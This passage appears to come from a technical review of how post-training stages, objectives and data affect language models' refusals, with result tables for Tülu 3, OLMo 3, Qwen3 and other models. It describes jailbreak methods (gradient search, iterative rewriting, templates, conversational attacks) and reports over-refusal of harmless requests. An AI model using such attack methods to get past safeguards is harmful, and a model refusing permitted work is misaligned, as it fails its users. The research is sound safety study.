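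Hermes 3 still refused most of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, even though refusals had been removed from its training data. Its score of 89.3 corresponds to about 48 mistakes on 450 prompts, so even if every mistake were a failure to refuse, it would have refused about 152 of the 200 unsafe prompts. It did much worse when a jailbreak text surrounded the request. One possible explanation is that the Llama 3.1 base model already tends to refuse bluntly worded requests and the Hermes data did not train this tendency away. Testing the base model on the same prompts would help to check this.

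Hermes 3 is also unusually sensitive to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. Teknium and colleagues note that with an empty system prompt, the largest version doesn't always act as a helpful assistant. Its refusal rate could therefore be quite different in a product whose system prompt includes instructions to be careful, so a single score describes the model only under the system prompt used in the test.

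### Models with a hidden ancestor

A model with "Llama 3.1" in its name may not have been trained directly from the Llama 3.1 base. NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B started from Meta's Instruct model, so it inherited all of Meta's post-training. Comparing it with Instruct tests what further training does to a finished assistant, but it should not be treated as a third-party alternative to Meta's pipeline.

Nemotron's safety average is 69.0, which is 7.5 points below that of its parent, Instruct. Nearly all of the drop comes from Do-Anything-Now, a family of jailbreaks, where the score fell from 80.0 to 36.3. Nemotron refused slightly more direct harmful requests than Instruct, scoring 84.4 against 80.6 on HarmBench. It also did better on XSTest and WildGuardTest, and worse on the other two tests. The extra training raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those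 of GPT-4 Turbo, from 33.4 to 66.1.

Ai2's figures for the smallest size include an even lower score, 46.4 for Magpie 8B. Ai2's model card doesn't list the base model for Magpie 8B, so the score can't be used to compare different ways of training the same base.

### The OLMo 3 audit

A newer comparison avoids some of these problems because all of its models belong to one open family, Ai2's OLMo 3 from 2025. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of its 7-billion-parameter versions, from the base model to the finished assistants. Unlike Ai2 in the Tülu 3 comparison, they had not developed the models they tested.

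The audit used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 types of hazard, and 436 of the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. A loading error lost the other four. Each model gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the answers. The audit included no harmless requests, so it did not measure over-refusal.

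OLMo 3 has two main kinds of assistant. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The names suggest two separate branches from the base, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a different family tree:

- The base model received SFT on reasoning examples, then DPO and RLVR, to become the final Think model.
- The Instruct branch started from the Think model as it stood after SFT. It then had its own SFT on examples without reasoning, followed by its own DPO and RLVR.
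- Five models called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studied 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, also reports that Instruct was trained from Think. Ettinger and colleagues chose this starting point because it raised scores on mathematics, code and other skills by 3.3 points on average. The final Instruct model therefore had one more round of SFT than the final Think model. That round included about 110,000 prompts from safety datasets, or 5% of the total.

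The table gives the unsafe rates that Latif and colleagues found. The last column gives the SORRY-Bench rates again, this time scored by the benchmark's own judge, a smaller model that labels more answers as fulfilling the request.

| OLMo 3 version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Final Instruct | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Final Think | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
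| RL-Zero, precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

Both finished assistants are much safer than the base model by this measure. The true improvement could be larger, because the base model ran without a chat format and its rambling can again be scored as safe.

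The gap between Think and Instruct is small by comparison. On the same prompts, Think's unsafe rate was higher by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.2) and by 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Reasoning training may not be the cause, because the extra safety examples in OLMo 3's Instruct branch could produce the same gap, as could the other differences in data and objectives. Latif and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as an effect of reasoning training. They also found more unsafe answers when they switched on reasoning in Qwen3 models without changing the weights, with an increase of 1.7 to 9.1 points depending on the model's size.

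### Reinforcement learning straight from the base

The RL-Zero models differ from one another in safety far more than the finished assistants do. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%, although they share a base model, a developer and a basic training method. They differ in their training prompts and in what earned reward, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled experiment among the released models, though the number of prompts also varied. None of them is a finished assistant, so the range shows how much the choice of training tasks can affect safety when no earlier stage has taught a model to refuse.

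The general version is worse than the base model on both benchmarks. A likely reason is that its training covered ordinary chat, where a response that engages with the request tends to get a higher reward than one that doesn't. This could teach a base model to answer questions well, including harmful ones. The base model might have given less harmful help because it was worse at answering.

The low unsafe rate of the version trained on precise instructions is harder to explain, because its reward came from meeting requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit, and these have nothing to do with harm. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, it even appears safer than the final Instruct model, with an unsafe rate of 18.1% against 24.1%. It may have learned to refuse, or to write text that meets formal requirements but contains little of substance, and either would count as safe. Testing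 it on harmless questions would help to separate the two explanations, since a model that had stopped giving substantive answers would do badly on those as well.

### Model families and size

Comparisons across many developers' models find equally large differences. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced HarmBench in 2024, they found that resistance to attacks differed widely between model families and did not depend on size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit, also found that models in the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations, whereas Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had very different safety profiles despite being nearly the same size. The audit concluded that post-training, more than architecture, determines how safely a model behaves.

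Consistency within a family is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. A developer who reuses its post-training methods from one model to the next usually reuses much of its pretraining data too, so either could explain why models in a family score similarly. The Llama 3.1 comparison is better evidence, because the base model is the same and the scores still differ by 30 points. Size can also matter within a family, since Meta's Instruct scored 10 points higher at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

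Latif and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with VibeThinker-3B, which they describe as a version of Qwen2.5-3B tuned for reasoning. VibeThinker gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe, compared with 15.5% for Qwen. This small difference depends on how the missing answers are treated. If they counted as safe, VibeThinker's unsafe rate would be 11.7%, lower than Qwen's. In a separate test with eight responses per prompt, VibeThinker answered every prompt at least once, and 16.6% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% for Qwen. The evidence therefore favors Qwen, but the first comparison alone would not have been enough to show that it was safer.

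### Why released models can't reveal the cause

Comparing finished models can show that models trained from the same base can differ widely in safety behavior. It can also help someone choose between them, as long as the tests resemble the intended use. For that choice, it doesn't matter whether a model refuses because of its data, its algorithm or its developer's opinions.

At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 differ in whether their data include refusals, whether SFT was the last stage, how their developers chose the checkpoint, and what the developers were trying to build. The 30-point gap between them isn't enough to determine how much each difference contributed. Adding models from other developers wouldn't necessarily help, because each would differ in several new ways.

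For many models, the differences in training aren't public. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested several developers' released assistants and found that one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The developers had not disclosed their alignment data and training pipelines, so the study could not tell which of the possible reasons explained the result. For its main analysis, it therefore trained base models under its own conditions.

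OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison because it controlled the whole training process. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse harmful requests with training it to keep its output safe while still helping where it can. One comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Another used o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the two kinds of safety training but also differed in architecture, data and general ability. Both comparisons showed similar patterns, which makes it more likely that the safety training caused the differences between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

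Outside researchers can partly isolate the effects of training stages when a developer releases its intermediate checkpoints. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) first tested four models that differed in data, objective and scale at once, so the comparison could not show which of these mattered. It then repeated the tests on successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, all built on the same base weights, so any change in behavior between two checkpoints had to come from the training stage between them.

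## Which training stages and algorithms make a model safer or less safe?

In open pipelines with published checkpoints, most of the increase in a model's refusals of harmful requests comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the preference training after it usually reverses part of that increase. No algorithm has been safest in every comparison. Reinforcement learning with an explicit safety reward has the best record, but only in small models, and its advantage can reverse under a different kind of attack.

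### Safety after each stage

The table shows Tülu 3's average safety score after each training stage, as reported in Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B* model card. Each average covers the same six tests used in the comparison with Hermes 3.

| Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

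DPO lowered the safety score at every model size. RLVR lowered it a little more in the two smaller models and raised it slightly in the largest. The 8-billion-parameter model's shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled, from 6.9 points to 14.5. The largest model lost only one point overall, but it also started from a lower SFT score.

The smallest model improved on most other tests over the same stages. Its score rose from 12.4 to 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 31.5 to 43.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its TruthfulQA accuracy also rose, from 46.8 to 55.0, so the later stages weakened refusals without worsening every measure that people call safety.

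Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found the same order when they attacked the four 8-billion-parameter checkpoints. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and allowed each attack ten queries per request. A gradient search uses the model's weights to find text that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to comply. Iterative rewriting uses a second language model to revise the request after each failure. Template attacks insert the request into prewritten text that disguises it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

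| Tülu 3 8B checkpoint | Gradient search | Iterative rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Every attack worked least often against the SFT checkpoint. DPO caused most of the later loss of robustness to gradient search and iterative rewriting, while RLVR weakened the model more against templates, where attack success rose by 23 percentage points. The six-test average fell by only 1.7 points at that stage, so a model can develop a large new weakness with little change in its average. The researchers repeated each attack with ten random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals are at most 3 points either way. Those intervals don't account for differences between training runs, since Tülu 3 has only one released run at this size.

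Latif and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in OLMo 3. On AILuminate, the Instruct branch's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% in the final model (from about 58 to about 118 of 1,200 prompts), far more than sampling error would explain. On SORRY-Bench it rose only from 3.0% to 3.9%, a difference of about four prompts. The Think branch's unsafe rate rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate but fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench.

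DPO reduced safety in all five cases: three sizes of Tülu 3 and two branches of OLMo 3. Ai2 built all of these models, so the results are much weaker evidence than five results from separate developers would be. Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on safety. Neither the attacks on Tülu 3 nor the OLMo 3 audit included harmless requests, so some of the lost refusals may have come with a welcome drop in unnecessary ones.

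### Why later stages can weaken refusals

This is probably because the later stages reward helpful or correct answers and do little to preserve refusals. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to a fixed set of preferences that includes few attacks, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards give too little weight to well-judged refusals.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is also computed only on the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, a change in how the model responds to a request for a weapon adds nothing to the penalty. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it more likely to attempt a difficult problem can also make it more likely to attempt a harmful task.

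The same reasoning applies to preference data that usually favors the fuller answer. It also implies that DPO should improve safety when enough pairs favor a refusal or a less harmful response. Li and colleagues found this with toxicity, which rose slightly after SFT and then fell after DPO on Anthropic's comparisons.

Neither the attacks on Tülu 3 nor the OLMo 3 audit tested this explanation, because both used finished checkpoints without changing their training. A direct test would rerun Tülu 3's DPO stage with more refusals among the preferred responses, and its RLVR stage with harmful prompts mixed in, to see whether the safety losses disappear.

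An experiment in *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this explanation. The researchers took assistants that already refused harmful requests and trained them further on harmless tasks such as school mathematics. With up to 50,000 tokens of training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's resistance to attack was similar whichever training method they used. With 200,000 tokens or more, attacks succeeded increasingly often against the versions trained with SFT and DPO. Harmless training can therefore weaken refusals. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so it supports the explanation for DPO better than for RLVR.

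### A final stage that rewards safety

If the problem is that training neglects refusals, a final stage that rewards safety should help. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of the assistant Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, allows a partial test of this. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both models the same way they attacked Tülu 3.

| Model | Gradient search | Iterative rewriting | Templates |
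|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Safety training helped considerably against iterative rewriting and slightly against templates, but gradient search succeeded nearly twice as often after it. The researchers point out that Qwen's developers trained the model on attacks written in natural language, while gradient search finds strings that look nothing like ordinary text. This could explain why protection against gradient search didn't improve, but not why it got so much worse, which would require some change in the model that made its refusals easier to overcome with this method.

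The gains also varied by subject. Against template attacks, they were largest for harassment. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful output per unit of compute from the safety-trained model than from the original. The researchers suspect that safety data cover some kinds of harm much more fully than others.

### DPO and PPO on the same preferences

DPO and PPO can produce different models from the same limited data. In Xu and colleagues' example with three possible responses, DPO moves probability to a response that no rater has seen.

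This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other. Suppose that each starts with a probability of 10% and that β is 0.1. Training then lowers the preferred response to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the preferred response is now half as likely. The combined probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 94.5%. If the prompt is a harmful request, some of those responses may be worse than the one that raters rejected.

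Xu and colleagues proved that the solutions PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize DPO's loss. They trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the preference data. The reward model also misjudged responses missing from the data, but PPO kept their probability low because it samples from the model being trained and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

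Their test on real preferences, published in 2024, used Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, and the safety comparisons collected by Dai and colleagues. Training started from two versions of the model, one that had received SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and one that had received additional SFT on the safe responses in the preference data. Evaluation models from Dai and colleagues' project scored safety and helpfulness, with higher scores being better.

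| Training | Starting model | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General SFT | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | General SFT | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | General SFT | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | General and safe SFT | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO | General and safe SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | General and safe SFT | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | General and safe SFT | 99.9% | −2.96 |

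PPO led DPO by 44 percentage points when both started from the general SFT model, and by 28 points when both started from the safe SFT model. According to Xu and colleagues, the gap was wider with the general model because its responses differed from those in the preference data, so DPO was learning to rank text that the model would seldom write. SFT on the safe responses brought the model's responses closer to the data.

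Iterative DPO deals with the mismatch more directly. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the safety rate was 99.7%, as good as PPO's. But this method needs a reward model and fresh responses, and the main attraction of DPO was that it needed neither. The resulting model was also much less helpful than the PPO model. Over-refusal could explain this combination of scores, but the researchers didn't measure it.

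The like-for-like result is 55.4% for DPO against 99.5% for PPO, though it applies to a single round of DPO on badly matched data. In a later comparison in the same work, the gap narrows to 95.8% against 99.5%, but that DPO run used safe SFT and filtered preferences, while the PPO scores are identical to those of the run from the general SFT model.

### Perfect training metrics, no refusals

DPO can also fail by changing the model too little, rather than by moving probability to unseen responses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to use DPO to make small Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests. Two attempts used preference pairs that other people had assembled. The other used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses and good refusals as the preferred ones.

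In this attempt, the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests, even though DPO's training "accuracy" was close to 100% and the margin between preferred and rejected responses reached 1.03. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%, but even that would be far below what the training metrics suggested.

DPO's metrics can look good while the model still complies, because they measure change from the starting model. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has gained more probability than the rejected one, so it can reach 100% while the rejected response is still far more likely. The average reward of the refusals was 0.85 and β was 0.1, so the log-probability of a typical refusal had risen by 8.5, making it almost 5,000 times as likely. But if the refusal is 40 tokens long and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about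 24% more likely, and an opening word of refusal with a probability of 1% rises to 1.2%. The model still begins by complying, so it never generates the rest of the refusal.

Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that DPO's metrics compare two complete texts, while the first token determines what the model does. The same weakness makes shallow alignment possible, but here it prevented the model from learning to refuse at all.

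After DPO failed, SFT on refusals worked. The final model, with 1.7 billion parameters, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests that it had not seen in training, up from about 1–3%. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. The researchers read the six responses that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found that only one gave harmful help.

This comparison of SFT and DPO isn't controlled, because the refusal examples were new and the most informative DPO attempt used an earlier generation of the model. The result is still consistent with how SFT works, since SFT directly raises the probability of the refusal's first token, regardless of what happens to other responses.

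### Comparing objectives on matched data

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the two approaches. Its loss is the SFT loss on the preferred response plus a term that shrinks as that response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In the earlier example, DPO's loss improved even though the preferred response's probability fell from 10% to 5%. The same drop would raise the SFT part of ORPO's loss by 0.69, so ORPO discourages drops that DPO permits. ORPO also needs no reference model.

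Vennemeyer and colleagues compared it with five other objectives in their study of training on harmless tasks. These were SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and two methods that label behavior in the prompt, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning adds a marker for safe or unsafe behavior to each example. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for some undesirable behavior to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will link such behavior to being asked for it. The researchers kept the tasks, model and optimization settings the same, and trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model.

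They conclude that the choice of objective makes little difference in short training runs and a large one in long runs, with SFT and DPO the most vulnerable and ORPO the least. Their averages over all training lengths give weaker support for this ranking. When models were trained on mathematics, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with SFT plus a KL penalty, which was supposed to be one of the safer methods. On the other three sets of tasks, the success rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with confidence intervals of almost 2 points either way. Averaging over short and long runs would hide an effect that appears only in long ones, but such an effect would also make the ranking irrelevant to anyone who trains briefly.

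Even in the longest runs, the safest objective, ORPO, wasn't clearly the best choice. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against ORPO and 9.3% against inoculation prompting. But ORPO scored 13.5 points lower on the mathematics test (60.0% versus 73.5%), which measured the skill the training was meant to teach.

The ranking changed again when the researchers measured personality instead of resistance to attack. They asked the models whether they agreed with narcissistic, manipulative or callous statements. In long runs, agreement rose under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, even though inoculation prompting had helped against attacks. Agreement did not change measurably under ORPO or the KL penalty. ORPO and DPO also had more information to learn from, because their rejected responses included unsafe ones, but DPO gained little from it.

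Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared objectives for teaching a base model to refuse harmful requests. They trained three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and with ORPO. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded, how often a mixture of direct and disguised requests from StrongREJECT succeeded, and how often the models refused safe prompts from XSTest.

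| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
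| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO resisted attacks better than plain SFT in all three models and refused fewer harmless requests, although the difference in over-refusal was small for Gemma. These two results are the best evidence for a preference objective. SFT with reasoning is the better choice when limiting over-refusal in Gemma or Qwen matters most.

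However, the training data were not fully matched. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO, which needs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, used a different set of 11,179 prompts. SFT does not train on rejected responses, so the advantage could come from those responses or the mix of prompts as much as from the formula. The confidence intervals, mostly 2 to 6 points either way, again do not include variation between training runs.

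Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of the models that produce refusals. For each model, they computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In all three base models, SFT and ORPO produced similar directions, while training with reasoning produced a different one. In Llama, a single component had the largest effect on refusals after SFT, but the effect was spread across several components after ORPO. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore rely on different internal mechanisms, which is one reason to expect different weaknesses under attack.

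### Imitation and reinforcement learning in reasoning models

The same question arises in the newer setting of reasoning models, because developers can teach them safety either by having them copy good reasoning (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or by rewarding their own (reinforcement learning). In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two reasoning models both ways. The SFT runs used three published safety-reasoning datasets, SafeChain, R2D-R1 and STAR-1. The reinforcement learning run used the STAR-1 prompts and a reward model that scored the responses. They measured safety with AttaQ, which rates answers to adversarial questions from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which gives the share of risky requests that a model refuses.

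| Training | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AttaQ | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B, AttaQ | Qwen3 8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning had the best safety scores throughout, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same prompts was only 0.02 to 0.07. Changing the SFT dataset changed scores by up to 0.39, and one dataset made Qwen3 clearly less safe than it had been without any training. A developer with a poor dataset would gain more from replacing it than from changing the algorithm.

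The benefit for reasoning ability was also modest. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, both models did best after reinforcement learning. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, SFT on STAR-1 lowered the distilled model's accuracy from 49.2% to 47.5%, but reinforcement learning did not lower it. Qwen3 scored higher on GPQA Diamond after SFT (59.8%) than after reinforcement learning (58.3%).

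The effect of SFT depended strongly on how well the examples fit the model. Training on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with the higher score but was the less safe of the two after training. The reasoning in STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, which had also supplied the distilled model's training data, and Jia and colleagues confirmed that the examples were more predictable to the distilled model than to Granite. This resembles the mismatch that hurt DPO in the work of Xu and colleagues. Training on fixed responses works best when they are close to what the model would write, and reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model trains on responses it generates itself.

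Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested models on both targeted attacks and harmless requests, neither of which were in Jia and colleagues' safety tests. They first gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct light SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then continued with more SFT, a version of DPO that includes an SFT term, or reinforcement learning. They also trained a version with reinforcement learning but without reasoning at either stage. They matched prompts and computing power.

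Five models were trained with each method, with harmful prompts making up between 10% and 90% of the training prompts. The results for each method form a curve of safety against over-refusal, so a method can't rank higher just by making models more cautious. Reinforcement learning with reasoning had the best curve, averaged over four kinds of attack. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also beat SFT with reasoning on this average. A larger share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models safer and more prone to refuse, but it barely changed the models trained with SFT or DPO.

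Part of the safety ranking depended on the type of attack. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning under gradient search, but less safe under iterative rewriting. A developer who mainly expects one of these attacks might therefore choose a different method from the one that is safest on average.

Kim and colleagues also saw reinforcement learning fail when every prompt was harmful. Any response without harmful content received the full reward, so a bare refusal scored as well as a careful answer. Responses became short, the reasoning disappeared, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Training only on harmful requests did nothing to preserve helpfulness, much as RLVR on mathematics alone is suspected of doing nothing to preserve refusals. They fixed the collapse by adding harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate reward for completing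 the task.

### Is any algorithm reliably safer?

No algorithm is reliably safer across these studies, and a good choice depends on how the model behaves before the stage begins. If a model almost never refuses, reinforcement learning has few refusals to reward. At a refusal rate of 2%, a group of eight sampled responses contains at least one refusal only about 15% of the time. SFT is the more dependable first step in that case, as the Portuguese model suggests, but it can make a model refuse too much. Nguyen and colleagues found over-refusal rates of 36% to 62% after plain SFT.

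For models that already refuse some of the time, the evidence most favors reinforcement learning with a reward for safety. It did better than DPO on fixed data in the 2024 experiment and better than SFT in most tests of reasoning models. However, all of those experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL also became easier to break by gradient search. DPO's safety results range from no effect to matching PPO, depending mainly on whether the comparisons involve responses the model would produce.

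For a model that already refuses well, the greater risk is a later training stage with no harmful prompts. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 suggest that developers should test every checkpoint on both harmful and harmless requests, since the last one may not be the safest. Releasing the SFT checkpoint instead is rarely practical. For Tülu 3 8B, it would lower the MATH score by 12 points and the AlpacaEval score by almost two thirds. Keeping harmful prompts in the later stages is more promising, but nobody has yet tested this on Tülu 3 by changing only that and repeating the rest of the pipeline.

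## How much do the training examples and the source of feedback matter?

Training examples can affect a model's safety more than the algorithm does. In 2024 Ai2 compared four models that three teams had built from Llama 3 or 3.1 8B with SFT alone. Their averages on the six safety tests used for Tülu 3 ranged from 43.5 to 93.1. Training settings differed too, but the data probably explain most of the range. The source of the feedback also affects what a model learns, though researchers have seldom measured its effect on refusals.

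### Adding safety examples

To measure how much its safety data contributed, Ai2 repeated Tülu 3's SFT stage without that data on the 8-billion-parameter model. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average of the other eleven tests went from 57.1 to 56.5, so the safety examples did not reduce the model's general ability.

Without dedicated safety data, the model was about as safe on these tests as Meta's finished assistant of the same size, which scored 75.2. It must have learned some of its refusals from another source. Many of the remaining training answers came from GPT-4o and other assistants, and some of those answers may have been refusals.

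The effect on over-refusal is harder to see because Ai2 published only the overall safety average for this test. It reported, though, that harmless prompts resembling harmful ones helped prevent over-refusal. The SFT checkpoint may still have been somewhat too cautious. Between that checkpoint and the final model, refusals on HarmBench fell from 98.4% to 94.7%, while the score on XSTest, which also penalizes refusing safe prompts, rose from 90.4 to 93.3.

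Leaving out harmless data instead raised the safety average slightly, to 95.2 without WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and to 93.5 without the mathematics data. Differences this small could be due to chance, but other experiments show that harmless data can weaken refusals considerably.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their effect on the model's weights resembled that of harmful ones. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions.

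Reddy and colleagues extended this idea to the whole Tülu 3 SFT dataset. They built a filtered version, SafeTulu, in four steps:

1. For each of the 939,343 training examples, they calculated how training on it would change a model's weights.
2. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety comparisons.
3. They scored each training example by how closely its weight change matched those of the unsafe responses.
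4. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores.

The score is justified by how a training step changes the loss on an unsafe response. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example, and h the gradient of the loss on the unsafe response. A small step of size η on the training example changes the weights by −ηg, which changes the loss on the unsafe response by about −η(g · h). If g · h is positive, that loss falls and the unsafe response becomes more likely, even if the training example is about an unrelated topic such as arithmetic.

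Full gradients would take up far too much memory, so the researchers used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and compressed the gradient of each layer in its last four blocks to 64 numbers. Processing the whole dataset then took about an hour on eight GPUs.

They first checked the method on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, comparing the insecure examples with closely matched secure ones. The method found a real signal, but its strength varied a great deal between models. An insecure example was more similar than a secure one to the model's harmful answers 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%.

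The next table compares training on all of Tülu 3 with training on SafeTulu. Gradient search is the attack described earlier, and the conversational attack approaches a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking questions. Over-refusal is measured with OR-Bench, a test made up of harmless prompts, and capability is the average score on six tests covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, code and medicine. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

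| Model | Gradient search | Conversational attack | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 → 37.0 | 43.0 → 36.3 | 65.3 → 65.1 | 33.0 → 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 → 30.3 | 42.7 → 39.7 | 70.9 → 67.1 | 25.2 → 25.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 → 41.3 | 47.0 → 43.3 | 49.5 → 51.1 | 22.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 → 7.0 | 41.7 → 37.7 | 68.6 → 66.5 | 50.9 → 51.3 |

Both attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and over-refusal changed little. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and corresponds to the 10.7-point drop for Qwen. Qwen's gain in capability probably isn't due to the choice of examples, since removing 20% of the data at random raised its average to 36.5.

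Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with three other ways of removing 20% of the data. The first removed examples at random. The second removed the examples that a language model, Qwen3 8B, rated worst for unsafe content. The third used the earlier gradient method of He and colleagues. The table shows the success rate of gradient search.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Language model filter | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
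|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
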